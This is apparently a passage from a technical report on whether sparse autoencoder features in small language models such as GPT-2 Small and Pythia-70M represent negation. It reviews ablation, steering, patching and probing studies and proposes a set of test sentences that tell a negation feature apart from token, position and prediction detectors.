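$$x_{\text{ablated}} = x - z_i\,d_i$$

$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + \alpha\,d_i$$

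$$x_{\text{patched}} = x + (z_i^{\text{other}} - z_i)\,d_i$$

The model then runs its remaining layers on the new vector. The effect is the change in some measure $m$ of the output, such as the log-probability of one next token minus that of another:

$$\text{effect} = m(x_{\text{new}}) - m(x)$$

All three interventions move the vector along $d_i$ by different amounts. Steering needs the most care because a large $\alpha$ can produce vectors that never occur in the model in practice, as probably happened when Ma and colleagues amplified their candidate reasoning features.

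The encoder determines when a feature is active, and the decoder direction determines what it adds. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared each feature's encoder and decoder directions. In SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, their average cosine similarity was about 0.8 in most layers and about 0.55 in early ones. In Llama 3.1 8B it was lower still. A feature can therefore respond to one token, such as " not", and promote others, such as " necessarily". Ablation tests only what the feature adds, so it can't confirm a claim about what activates the feature, as Liu and Deng point out.

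### Removing " not" and removing denial

Suppose a model reads "She did not open the door. When he arrived, the door was". Let $m$ be the log-probability of " closed" minus that of " open". The numbers below are invented.

| First sentence | Unchanged model | " not" feature removed | Denial feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| She did not open the door. | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| She failed to open the door. | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
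| She never opened the door. | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| She opened the door. | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

On the first sentence, the two ablations have exactly the same effect. We should expect this, because the model can only tell that the door stayed closed from the word " not". A feature that carries the word to later layers is a real cause of the prediction, even if it has no connection with any other form of negation. Steering has the same problem, because adding the " not" direction to a plain sentence may give later layers the same signal as the word itself.

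The second and third rows separate the two features. If removing a feature also weakens the preference for " closed" after "failed to" and "never", a detector of " not" can't explain the result. Ablating an inactive feature does nothing, so part of this test repeats what activations already show. The test adds information when the feature is active on all three wordings. For example, a feature for gloomy words might be active on "failed", but removing it should have little effect on the preference for " closed".

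The first column also matters, because if a small model doesn't already prefer " closed" after "failed to", an ablation has no preference to remove and the test gives no evidence about the feature.

### Agreement circuits in Pythia-70M

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used patching to find the features behind subject-verb agreement. "The girl that the teacher sees" should continue with "has", and "The girls that the teacher sees" with "have". Patching every feature separately would take too long, so they estimated each effect from the gradient:

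$$\text{effect}_i \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}\,\big(z_i^{\text{other}} - z_i\big)$$

They averaged the gradient over ten points between the two activations for better accuracy. They kept the features with the largest effects and called the result a circuit.

About 100 nodes, mostly features at particular token positions, were enough to explain most of Pythia-70M's performance on the task. Explaining half of it with neurons took about 1,500. Some features in the circuits detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start or end of the phrase after the subject, and others promote a verb form.

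The circuit for agreement across a relative clause ("that the teacher sees") shares over 85% of its features with the one for agreement across a prepositional phrase ("near the cars"). The same features do the same job in different constructions, which supports a grammatical reading over one tied to a fixed word sequence. This is close to the transfer test that a negation feature would need. But the relative-clause circuit that Marks and colleagues annotated accounts for only about a fifth of the model's performance. They also left the first third of each circuit out of their evaluation, because early components typically process specific tokens and the test sentences contained different ones (a feature for "girls" doesn't help with "secretaries").

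Some of their other circuits show that what activates a feature can be only loosely connected to its effect. Pythia-70M predicts "to" after both "They were excited" and "They asked us", but it uses separate features for the two cases. Sorting features only by the tokens they promote would group these together. In a circuit for continuing numbered lists, early features detect the token "3", while later ones also seem to cover "iii" and "Three". The later features seem to track something closer to meaning, though this description comes from inspecting the features and not from a controlled test.

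### Removing unwanted features

Marks and colleagues also used ablation to correct a classifier built on Pythia-70M. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but in its training data all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so it learned to rely heavily on gender. They found 67 features behind its decisions, read their dashboards, judged 55 irrelevant to profession and set those to zero. They tested the edited classifier on equal numbers of men and women in each job.

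| Change to the classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
| 55 chosen features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |

This is an impressive result for a 70-million-parameter model, and it shows that feature labels can be accurate enough to be useful. It doesn't show that the 55 features represent gender as a concept. Many features in the circuit detect gendered pronouns or names. Biographies indicate gender mostly through those words, so removing the detectors removes nearly all the gender information, whether or not the model also has a more general gender feature.

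People may also favour meaning when they label features. When Marks and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to describe features, a common mistake was to label them by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlook grammatical context, such as plural nouns.

### Names and their order in GPT-2 Small

A more demanding test changes one property of a text and checks that the others stay the same. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) did this in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with " Mary". They described each sentence by three attributes: the recipient's name, the giver's name, and which name comes first.

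For each value of an attribute, they averaged the activations over all sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average. This gives a vector $u$ for, say, "the recipient is Mary". To change the recipient to Anna, they replaced one vector with another:

$$a_{\text{edited}} = a - u_{\text{recipient}=\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{recipient}=\text{Anna}}$$

An edit succeeds if the model predicts the same token as it does when the researchers patch in the real activation from the sentence about Anna. They judged SAEs against these vectors by making the same change with SAE features, removing one and adding another.

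They chose the two features in two ways. One way was to take the features that brought the activation closest to the real one. The other was to take the features whose activity best matched the attribute, measured by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A feature active whenever Mary appears, half the time as recipient and half as giver, would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67 for "the recipient is Mary". The score therefore distinguishes a feature that detects the name from one that detects the name in a particular role.

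SAEs that keep only the largest activations came close to the standard when trained on the task's own sentences, especially when the researchers ignored what the features appeared to represent. The features that best changed the output were apparently not always those with the best-fitting description. The usual type of SAE did markedly worse, and worse still when trained on ordinary web text, as most public SAEs are.

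Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed, because an edit can produce the right output for the wrong reason. If an SAE had a separate feature for every combination of two names and an order, swapping one such feature for another would produce the right name, but only by replacing everything else as well. An edit that turns "opened" into "did not open" would need a similar check, because it could bring in the wording of the denial as well as its meaning.

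No single word expresses the order of the names, so a feature that changes only the order is hard to explain as a token detector. It could still be positional, because each template puts the names in fixed places. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that relying on templates and having to choose the attributes in advance are major limitations.

### Swapping "chain-of-thought" features

Chen and colleagues patched whole groups of features in Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B. Each mathematics problem appeared once by itself and once after three worked examples. For a set of features $S$, they took the activations $h$ from the run with examples and put them into the run without:

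$$h_{\text{patched}}[S] = h_{\text{examples}}[S], \qquad h_{\text{patched}}[\text{rest}] = h_{\text{plain}}[\text{rest}]$$

They did this in layer 2, at the final token only, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. $S$ contained the $K$ features whose activations differed most between the two runs.

In Pythia-2.8B, patching just two features raised the log-probability by more than 2.5 with one size of SAE and more than 3.2 with another. In Pythia-70M, patching 20 features raised it about as often as it lowered it, by as much as 30 in either direction. Patching more features lowered the average change, to about −8 with the smaller SAE. Chen and colleagues called this a clear scale threshold in their preprint. Their published abstract refers more cautiously to a contrast between the two scales, which is as much as results from two models can support.

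The larger model's gain from patching doesn't establish that the features represent reasoning. Worked examples also show the model what an answer looks like, so the patched features might only carry the information that a number should come next. A control with examples in the same format but nonsensical steps would help separate these explanations. Pythia-70M probably can't solve the problems with or without examples, so its failure is weak evidence about its features.

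Random sets of features often did better than the top-ranked ones in Pythia-2.8B. Chen and colleagues conclude that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features. They may be right, but they drew the random features from the whole SAE, and even 128 features are only about 1% of the 10,240 in the smaller SAE. Most would normally be inactive in both runs, so swapping them would do nothing. Some of the gain might come from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, which replaces the original vector during patching.

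The study also had GPT-3.5 describe features and predict their activations from the descriptions. With worked examples, the correlation between predicted and real activations averaged 0.056 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.018 in Pythia-70M, where 1 would be perfect. The descriptions were almost useless for predicting when the features were active, even where patching had a clear effect.

### Sorting features by the tokens they promote

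Liu and Deng try to identify semantic features from the weights alone, without any example texts. They multiply a feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to score next tokens, which gives the feature a score for every token in the vocabulary. The feature counts as semantic if its highest-scoring tokens pass three tests. With $k = 10$ top tokens $t_i$, whose embedding vectors are $e_i$, the first two measures are

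$$L = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{lev}(t_i,t_j)}{\max(|t_i|,|t_j|)}\right), \qquad C = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

Here $\mathrm{lev}$ is the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits that turn one token into the other. $L$ is therefore high when the tokens have similar spellings, and $C$ is high when the model represents them similarly. The third measure is the entropy of the top 100 scores after a softmax turns them into probabilities $p_i$:

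$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{100} p_i \log p_i$$

It is low when a few tokens dominate. Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median for a layer two thirds of the way through the model. On average, 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B passed all three tests. These shares depend heavily on the cutoffs. In Gemma 2 9B, the share ranges from 50% with lenient cutoffs to 10% with strict ones, although the pattern across layers stays much the same.

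Removing a semantic feature changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with at most 0.13 for a non-semantic feature active at the same place. This confirms that the weights predict an effect on the output. However, the comparison favors the semantic features. Liu and Deng tested each one where it was most active and measured the token it was already known to promote. They matched the lengths of the two features' directions but do not describe matching their activations.

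A feature can also matter without promoting any recognisable set of tokens. Liu and Deng found many features that mainly influence where the next layer's attention goes. For example, a feature that is active on " not" could make later tokens such as " door" take more information from that position.

### Do variants of one word amount to a meaning?

The spelling measure gives high scores to something close to the opposite of a semantic feature in the sense used here. The tokens " not", "not", " Not" and "Not" have an $L$ of 0.65, while " not", " never", " nobody" and " failed", which express negation in four ways, have an $L$ of 0.27. Both lists would clear the cutoff of 0.195 for Gemma 2 9B, but the variants of a single word would count as much better evidence of meaning.

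Such variants arguably should count. A language model receives "not" and "Not" as unrelated entries in its vocabulary, so a feature that groups them has captured something beyond the individual token. The argument is stronger when the words come from different languages. One feature in Liu and Deng's sample promotes "your" together with Lithuanian, Thai and Korean equivalents, a grouping that spelling can't explain.

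But the entries in each of these lists share at most the meaning of a word, and sometimes not even that. Another feature that passed all three tests promotes "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust", so it groups a word with its opposites. Yet another promotes "ex", "EX" and "exh", which share little besides letters. Llama 3 70B's judgments closely matched the classification (a kappa of 0.83), but it was instructed to accept variants of one word as a coherent meaning. It was also given only features that had passed all three tests or failed all three, which left out the harder cases.

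Ablation and steering can't settle whether a feature represents negation. A feature that promotes every spelling of "not" may be active on " did", where "not" is a likely next word, and play no role after the sentence has denied something. Another feature might respond to denial but promote " yet", " any" and " closed", and it could easily fail the tests because those tokens have little in common.

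## Has a negation feature been found in a small model?

Nobody seems to have shown that GPT-2 Small or Pythia-70M has a feature for negation. One study concludes that GPT-2 Small doesn't represent negation as an abstraction. Another finds attention heads in the same model that appear to handle negation, and several public feature labels mention negation. But none of this evidence separates the meaning of negation well enough from the words that express it.

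### What negation does to a sentence

In logic, negation turns a statement into one with the opposite truth value. "She did not open the door" is true exactly when "She opened the door" is false. Negation in natural languages is more complicated, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Negation* (2015) explains. English can express it with an adverb ("not", "never"), a pronoun ("nobody"), a prefix ("unhappy") or a verb ("fail to"). *Annotation of negation cues and their scope* (Morante, Schrauwen and Daelemans, 2011), a guide to marking negation in texts by hand, has separate sections on prefixes and suffixes, contractions, multiword cues, and double negation.

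These forms differ in meaning. If "Chris is happy" is false, "Chris is not happy" must be true, but "Chris is unhappy" can still be false, because Chris may be neither happy nor unhappy. The prefix in "untie" reverses an action rather than denying a statement. A feature that responds to "not happy" but does not respond to "unhappy" could therefore still represent one kind of negation.

A negation also has a scope, the part of the sentence it applies to. "At no time were we alone" denies that we were alone, while "In no time we were alone" means that we soon were. Both contain "no time", but in the second sentence the negation applies only to the opening phrase. The word "ever" can be added to the first sentence ("At no time were we ever alone") but not to the second ("In no time we were ever alone"). Linguists call "ever", "any" and similar words negative polarity items because they mostly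 need a negation or something like it nearby.

The scope of a negation is sometimes ambiguous. "She didn't marry him because he's poor" can mean that his poverty prevented the wedding, or that she married him for some other reason. A model given only that sentence receives the same tokens under both readings, so every feature has the same activations. The sentence can serve as a test only if earlier text makes one reading clear.

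"Not" can also appear without denying the clause it stands in, as in "not only" and "whether or not". "If she did not open the door, he did" contains a negated clause, but the writer doesn't claim that she left the door closed. A feature for negated clauses should be active on this sentence, but a feature for things the writer denies should not.

The logician Gottlob Frege asked which sentences in a group such as "Christ is immortal", "Christ lives forever" and "Christ is mortal" express negative thoughts. The first has a negative prefix but means much the same as the second. Frege's question has no agreed answer, so a researcher has to decide which sentences count as negative before looking at any activations.

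### Wrong answers don't prove a missing representation

The first evidence about negation in language models came from their behaviour. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces the debate back to BERT. In 2020 Kassner and Schütze argued that training on raw text doesn't teach models enough about negation. Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) and Kletz and colleagues (2023) then found that some BERT-type models respond to negation given enough context.

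Kim, Koo and Lim report in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies* that even much larger models often fail to account for how negation changes a question. They also object that many tests don't distinguish wrong answers caused by the negation from those given because the model lacks the relevant fact. That objection is more serious for a small model, which stores fewer facts.

Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy and sensitivity on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Accuracy is the share of prompts on which a model scores the right answer above the wrong one, which for a negated prompt is the answer that would fit without "not". Sensitivity is the share of prompt pairs in which adding "not" shifts the scores toward the right answer, even if the wrong one still scores higher. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy was 95.2% without negation and 50.5% with it, but its sensitivity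 was 97.4%. The other five models showed the same pattern.

So the models detect "not" but often still give the wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues attribute these errors to attention in the later layers, which promotes words associated with "amphibian", such as "frog". Disabling that attention from a well-chosen layer onwards raised Llama's accuracy on negated prompts to 67.8%.

In a second example, *Represented but misread* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, to read off whether negated statements about geography were true. The probes were right about every statement, even in two base models that answered badly. OLMo 2 made only weak use of the information, and Apertus tended to rank false statements above true ones. Poor accuracy on negation therefore doesn't establish that a model lacks the information.

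### Two studies of GPT-2 Small

Tariq and colleagues base their conclusion about GPT-2 Small on behaviour of this kind. According to the abstract of their paper from the 2026 ICLR conference, the model's accuracy was close to random on artificial tasks that required it to extract logical information. They say it relied on "bag-of-words" heuristics, which use the words in a text but ignore their order. Such heuristics can't distinguish "She opened the window, not the door" from "She opened the door, not the window".

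The abstract gives no accuracy figures and doesn't describe the tasks. GPT-2 Small is weak and wasn't trained to follow instructions, so it might fail a task for reasons unrelated to negation. The result could mean that the model has no abstract representation of negation, or that it has one but doesn't use it well. The first seems more likely for a model this small, though accuracy alone can't confirm it.

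Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They wrote 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences from eight templates, and measured how negation changes the probability of a target token $t$:

$$\text{NES} = \log P(t \mid \text{affirmative}) - \log P(t \mid \text{negated})$$

Al Mofael and colleagues count a positive score as a failure, which is hard to accept. If the target is " Paris" after "The capital of France is", adding " not" should make " Paris" less likely, so a model that handles negation well should get a positive score. In the template about capitals, every pair scored above zero and the mean was 2.04, so negation made the target about 7.7 times less likely on average. They report this as a failure rate of 100%.

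A fall in a word's probability after " not" doesn't prove that the model represents the meaning of the negation. Words such as " only" and " necessarily" become much more likely there, so most other words must become less likely in any case.

The same problem affects their search for the attention heads responsible. They used sentences about abilities, negated with "never", "does not", "doesn't", "cannot" or "can't". The score averaged 0.96 on this template. They first ran the negated sentences with some heads' outputs replaced by those from the matching affirmative sentences. If those heads carried the difference between affirming and denying, this should have made the two runs more alike and moved the score towards zero. For the heads they identified, in layers 4 to 6, the score rose instead. It also rose when they set those heads' outputs to zero.

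Al Mofael and colleagues interpret both rises as a drift towards the affirmative reading. But since they changed only the negated run, a rise means the target became even less likely after the negation. This could be because these heads normally help promote a plausible verb, such as " jump", in any sentence about an ability. Removing the same heads in the affirmative runs would test this.

Removing random heads had little effect, so the selected heads matter to the prediction. On xNot360, an outside collection of 360 sentence pairs, removing the selected heads moved the average score slightly in the opposite direction, from 0.762 to 0.755. The study didn't use an SAE, so it identifies no feature that could be labeled.

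Separating negated sentences from plain ones almost perfectly wouldn't settle whether a feature in a small model tracks the meaning of negation. *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025) looked for single dimensions of BERT's embeddings that separate the two kinds of sentence. Thirteen had an importance score of at least 0.8, and the highest score was 0.9987. For pairs in which one word was replaced by its antonym, the highest score was nearly as high but belonged to a different dimension. Both sets of pairs reverse meaning, so it isn't clear that the top negation dimension tracks that reversal.

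### Larger models have better candidates

Tariq and colleagues then moved from GPT-2 Small to Gemma 2 27B, which is about 200 times as large. They used invented words to keep the model from relying on facts learned in training. A reader can ignore "cannot" in "Penguins cannot fly" and still know whether penguins fly, but needs the "cannot" in "The dax cannot blick" to know whether the dax can blick.

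One study found a small set of features in layer 10 that respond to "no", "never", "fail" and "un-". Intervening on these features could invert the model's logical state. Ablating features in earlier layers weakened the later representations by about 40%.

This is probably the best evidence so far for a general negation feature in any model. The four forms share neither spelling nor grammar, which rules out a detector for one token or one transition. But a detector for a list of negative words would also respond to all four. The abstract mentions no test of such words where they don't negate, as in "without fail", which means "always". The effect of the ablation is also ambiguous, because later features would depend on earlier ones whether the earlier ones detected negative words or denials.

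The study also does not show that negation features appear only in large models. Its abstract describes different tests for the two models and does not mention a search for the same features in GPT-2 Small.

Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, wrote pairs of sentences in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese that differ only in polarity (whether they affirm or deny). In each of three models, they looked for a single SAE feature that could add or remove negation when the model translated a sentence. They then recorded which tokens activated each feature in 150 negated and 150 affirmative sentences per language. The table gives some of the English tokens that activated the features most often.

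| Feature | Active on, in negated / affirmative sentences |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 4 | "not" 132 / 0, "cannot" 18 / 0, "the" 23 / 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 13 | full stop 83 / 0, "the" 19 / 0, "read" 5 / 0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, layer 10 | "not" 132 / 0, full stop 107 / 0, "the" 37 / 0 |

The Gemma feature detects negative markers in all four languages, so it isn't tied to one token, but it still responds mainly to the marker. In Chinese it was also active on the word for "very" in 41 of the affirmative sentences. That word often stands before an adjective, where the negative marker would go, so the feature's activation seems to depend partly on position in the sentence.

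The Llama feature is a better candidate. It was active on the final full stop, several words after the negation, in 83 of the 150 negated English sentences, and never on a full stop in the affirmative ones. It must therefore respond to more than the current token, but it may only register that the word "not" appeared earlier. The sentences can't rule this out because none of them contains "not only", where "not" appears without negating the statement.

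Adding the Gemma feature's direction negated 96% of the affirmative English sentences in translation, and subtracting it removed the negation from 91% of the negated ones. The figures for the Llama feature were 83.8% and 91%. The Gemma feature, which looks most like a marker detector, therefore gives at least as much control over polarity as the Llama feature, which looks closer to representing meaning.

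Nguyen and colleagues leave negation through "un-" and "fail" for future work. In one check, models translated 44 negated Chinese sentences with words like "unwilling" instead of an explicit "not", and an intervention reversed the meaning in 30 of them. The intervention used a direction computed from the average difference between negated and affirmative activations, not an SAE feature. The Chinese sentences contained the ordinary negative marker, so the result shows that the models can express the change in several ways, but it is weak evidence about whether the direction would respond to "unwilling" as input.

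### Negation without a negation feature

A model might also handle negation without having one feature for it. Zhou and colleagues used SAEs to look for features that help Llama 3.1 8B complete negated prompts. They checked about 50 features for each of roughly 20 prompts and found interpretable ones for eight. These features promote specific answers. One promotes "Windows" and ".exe" for "operating systems that are not open source". Another promotes "plastic" and "trash" for "not biodegradable", although those words would also suit a feature for waste in general.

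Zhou and colleagues argue that the model mostly builds a representation of the alternative, such as "solid" for "not gas", and to a lesser extent suppresses the original idea. In the running example, "did not open the door" might activate a feature for closed doors. That feature would correctly represent what the negation implies about the door, but it would not activate on "did not reply".

*How Language Models Compute Negation*, a study of Gemma 3 and Qwen3, also finds no separate mechanism that flips the answer at the end. The models first combine the negation with the relation in the sentence, such as "is the capital of", and pass the result on in the middle and later layers. They then move away from the original answer, partly by attending less to the subject.

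Detecting a negation and determining its effect on truth may also be separate steps. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that early layers mostly represent whether a statement is affirmative or negated. At layer 7, a direction that separates true from false statements, but with the sign reversed for negated ones, explained about 38% of the variance related to truth. A direction that works the same way for both kinds explained only about 10%, but it became the stronger of the two by the middle layers.

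*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a similar division for comparing two sentences, in which a model checks whether they describe the same event and whether their polarities match, then combines the two results. "She did not open the door" and "She opened the door" describe the same event with opposite polarity, so they contradict each other. A polarity feature would help with this comparison, but it wouldn't indicate which sentence is true.

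These findings come from models of several billion parameters, and small models may work differently. Still, the findings suggest what else to look for in a small model if no general negation feature is found.

### What the public labels establish

Neuronpedia lists several GPT-2 Small features whose labels mention negation, and it reports each feature's density, the share of tokens on which it is active. The five below come from Joseph Bloom's SAEs, and all their densities are based on the same number of OpenWebText passages, about 3.1 million tokens in total.

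| Layer | One of its labels | Density |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "the word 'not' and its variations, focusing on negation" | 0.224% |
| 5 | "the negation of statements or propositions" | 0.030% |
| 7 | "terms related to negation, primarily the word 'Not'" | 0.084% |
| 10 | "phrases indicating a negation or contradiction" | 0.141% |
| 10 | "negative statements or denials containing the word 'not'" | 0.103% |

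The densities alone cast doubt on some of these labels. The layer 0 feature depends only on the token and its position, so its density roughly indicates how common "not" and closely related words are. A feature for negation in general should be active at least once in every negated clause, so its density should be at least about as high. The layer 5 feature's density on Neuronpedia is less than a seventh of the layer 0 feature's. Unless most of the layer 0 feature's activity is on words other than "not", the layer 5 feature must be inactive on most negations.

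The other three also have lower densities than the layer 0 feature, as one would expect if the SAEs divide "not" among several contexts.

According to Neuronpedia, the layer 7 feature promotes endings of words that begin with "not", such as "ifications" and "withstanding". As with the "negation or contradiction" feature in layer 10, this suggests that the feature tracks the token rather than its meaning. The last feature in the table promotes " advisable", " acceptable", " feasible" and " happening", which often come after "is not", so it may have more to do with predicting the next word than with denial.

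A Llama 3.1 8B feature labelled "negations and their context in various scenarios" raises the same question. Neuronpedia shows that it promotes " but", " any" and " anymore", as well as German "sondern" and Spanish "sino", which both mean "but rather" and normally follow a negation. A feature for negation might well promote these words, but so might one that only tracks which words are likely to come next.

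Neuronpedia lists a feature that GPT-4o mini labelled "questions and expressions of doubt or negation", in an SAE for the output of Pythia-70M's second layer. The feature is active on 0.492% of tokens. The tokens it promotes include " mistaken" and "lessness", which have some connection with negation, but also " populations", " chase" and "ahoma", which have none.

The label is hard to test because it covers questions, doubt and negation. English grammar offers at least two possible surface explanations for this combination. Questions and negations both use the verb "do", as in "Did she open it?" and "She did not open it". And "any" is natural in all three, as in "Did she open any doors?", "I doubt she opened any doors" and "She didn't open any doors". A feature for "do", or for places where "any" is likely, could therefore have top passages that look like a mixture of the three.

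A second Pythia-70M feature, from the same SAE, has the label "occurrences of the prefix 'un-,' indicating negation or reversal". Neuronpedia shows no score for how well this label predicts the feature's activations. The feature's density is 0.085%. The vocabulary entries it promotes most strongly are mainly line breaks and placeholders that stand for no real token, and many have identical scores, so they don't help interpret the feature.

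Even if the label is accurate, the feature covers only one form of negation. It may instead respond to the letters "un", in which case it would also be active on "uncle" or "unite" if the tokenizer splits those words after "un". Readers can test this on Neuronpedia by entering "unhappy", "untie" and "uncle" and comparing the feature's activations.

At most, these labels make the features candidates for a proper test.

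### Five explanations and eight sentences

Suppose a candidate feature is active on "She did not open the door" and silent on "She opened the door". Five explanations are worth separating:

- **Token:** it responds to " not".
- **Transition:** it responds to " not" directly after " did".
- **Position:** it responds to the sixth token of the sentence.
- **Prediction:** it responds where words such as "any", "ever" or "anymore" become likely.
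- **Negation:** it responds when the sentence denies that the door was opened.

Each test sentence below should follow the same short, neutral opening, such as "It was late.", so that the test sentence does not come first. The table shows whether each explanation predicts an activation anywhere in the test sentence.

| Test sentence | Token | Transition | Position | Prediction | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
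| 1. She did not open the door. | active | active | active | active | active |
| 2. She opened the door. | silent | silent | silent | silent | silent |
| 3. She had not opened the door. | active | silent | active | active | active |
| 4. She never opened the door. | silent | silent | active | active | active |
| 5. She left the door unopened. | silent | silent | active | silent | active |
| 6. Did she open the door? | silent | silent | active | active | silent |
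| 7. Whether or not she opened the door, he left. | active | silent | active | active | silent |
| 8. She did eventually open the door. | silent | silent | active | silent | silent |

If the feature activates on sentence 3, the transition explanation is ruled out, because " not" now follows " had". If it does not activate there, the other four explanations are ruled out. Activation on sentence 4 rules out both the token and the transition explanations, since that sentence contains no "not".

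Sentence 5 has a negative prefix, but "unopened" doesn't make "any" much more likely. An activation there leaves only position and negation. Sentence 8 then separates those two, because it is as long as sentence 1 and denies nothing. A feature that is active on it can't be explained by negation, and one that is silent isn't a detector for the sixth token. (Catching a feature that rises gradually along the input requires moving the sentences as well.)

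Sentence 6 is the main test of the prediction explanation. Questions allow "any" and "ever" without denying anything, so prediction is ruled out if the feature stays inactive, and negation is ruled out if it activates. Sentence 7 contains "not" but leaves open whether she opened the door. If the feature activates there, that also counts against negation, because the model has already processed "Whether or" when it reaches " not".

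If exactly one of the five explanations is right, sentences 4, 5 and 7 are enough to identify it. A feature for negation would be active on 4 and 5 and inactive on 7, and no other column has that pattern.

Real features may fit none of the columns, which is why the other sentences are useful. For example, a feature for a list of words that includes " not" and " never" would be active on sentences 4 and 7 and inactive on 5, like a feature for prediction, but it would differ by being inactive on the question in sentence 6. If the list also included "un", the feature would match the position column on sentences 4, 5 and 7 but not on 6 and 8, where it would be inactive.

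A feature for clause negation could reasonably be inactive on sentence 5, because "unopened" describes the door, while "did not open" negates a whole clause. If the feature is active on sentences 1, 3 and 4 and inactive on all the others, the narrower label "negated clauses" is still possible. Sentences with "nobody" and "failed to" would then help to show how far the feature extends.

None of the eight sentences tests scope. Reading the activations token by token in "She did not open the door, but he opened the window" would test it. A feature that carries the negation forward through the clause, as the Llama feature seems to, should be active on " door" and inactive on " window". A feature that only registers an earlier "not" would probably stay active on both. Moving the negation to the second clause, as in "She opened the door, but he did not open the window", checks that the difference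 doesn't come from the nouns or their positions.

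## Does the fault lie in the model or in the autoencoder?

A search of an SAE's features might find none for negation for at least three reasons. The model may not represent negation. It may represent negation in a form that only many SAE features together can capture. Or the model may represent negation well, but SAE training produces other features instead because they reduce the loss more. For the topic of a text, there is good evidence that SAE training is at least partly responsible, because a different training method recovers more topic information from the same model. For negation, the question is still open.

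### Reading the model's vectors directly

A linear probe can look for negation in the model without going through an SAE. It takes the vector $x$ at some token and computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

where training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 on negated sentences and close to 0 on plain ones.

A probe's high accuracy on sentences like those in its training set would prove very little. Suppose the model has three unrelated directions, one each for " not", " never" and " nobody". A probe whose $w$ is the sum of the three will detect all three words, although nothing in the model connects them. The test set therefore needs wordings the probe has not seen, such as "failed to open" and "left the door unopened", and sentences such as "Whether or not she opened the door, he left." If a probe trained on "not" and "never" handles these correctly, the different wordings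 probably have something in common inside the model.

One can then train a second probe on the activations of all the SAE's features and compare both probes with the best single feature.

| Result on new wordings | Model lacks negation | Negation is spread over many features | SAE passes negation over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's vectors | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Probe on all SAE features | fails | succeeds | fails |
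| Best single SAE feature | fails | fails | fails |

Real results would be less clear-cut, since an SAE could lose part of the information and spread the rest across several features. The model and the SAE can also both be at fault. A linear probe reads along a single direction, so if it succeeds, an SAE could in principle have had one feature that captured the same information. A failed probe is weaker evidence, because the model might encode negation in a way that no single direction captures.

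Nobody seems to have run this comparison for negation in GPT-2 Small or Pythia-70M. Tariq and colleagues evaluated GPT-2 Small's answers, not its internal vectors.

### Readable features from an untrained model

A model may have learned nothing about negation even if an SAE yields a feature with a clear label like "negation". *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such labels are evidence of learning by using models that had learned nothing.

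They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised copies of each model. In one copy, they replaced all the weights with random numbers of similar size. In another, they did the same but kept the trained token vectors. A third copy was the model before its first training step. As a control, they used the trained model but gave every occurrence of every token a new random vector, so " not" had a different vector each time it appeared.

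They then sampled 100 features per SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B label them, and scored the labels with EleutherAI's fuzzing test. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the control's scores were close to chance. Measures of reconstruction quality were often similar too.

The control suggests why, since " not" still starts as the same vector every time in a randomised model, and random layers don't erase that regularity. Heap and colleagues give a simple version of the argument. If a vector is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$ with most entries of $z$ equal to zero, then multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. The directions change, but the same sparse list $z$ describes the new vector, and training an SAE may recover it. They also find signs that random networks make their inputs look sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

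A readable label doesn't show that the model represents negation. A randomised transformer doesn't represent "did not open" as a denial, yet an SAE trained on it could easily have a feature for " not", and a labelling model given that feature's top passages might well call it "negation".

The result is weaker for small models, the subject of this report. In small models such as Pythia-70M, the randomised versions had relatively low scores, and the gap between trained and randomised versions narrowed only as the models grew. Bricken and colleagues had also found that such scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. So the paper's title overstates the case for small models, although a label can beat a random baseline and still be wrong.

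Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of its total activation that falls on vocabulary item $t$ in its top passages, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

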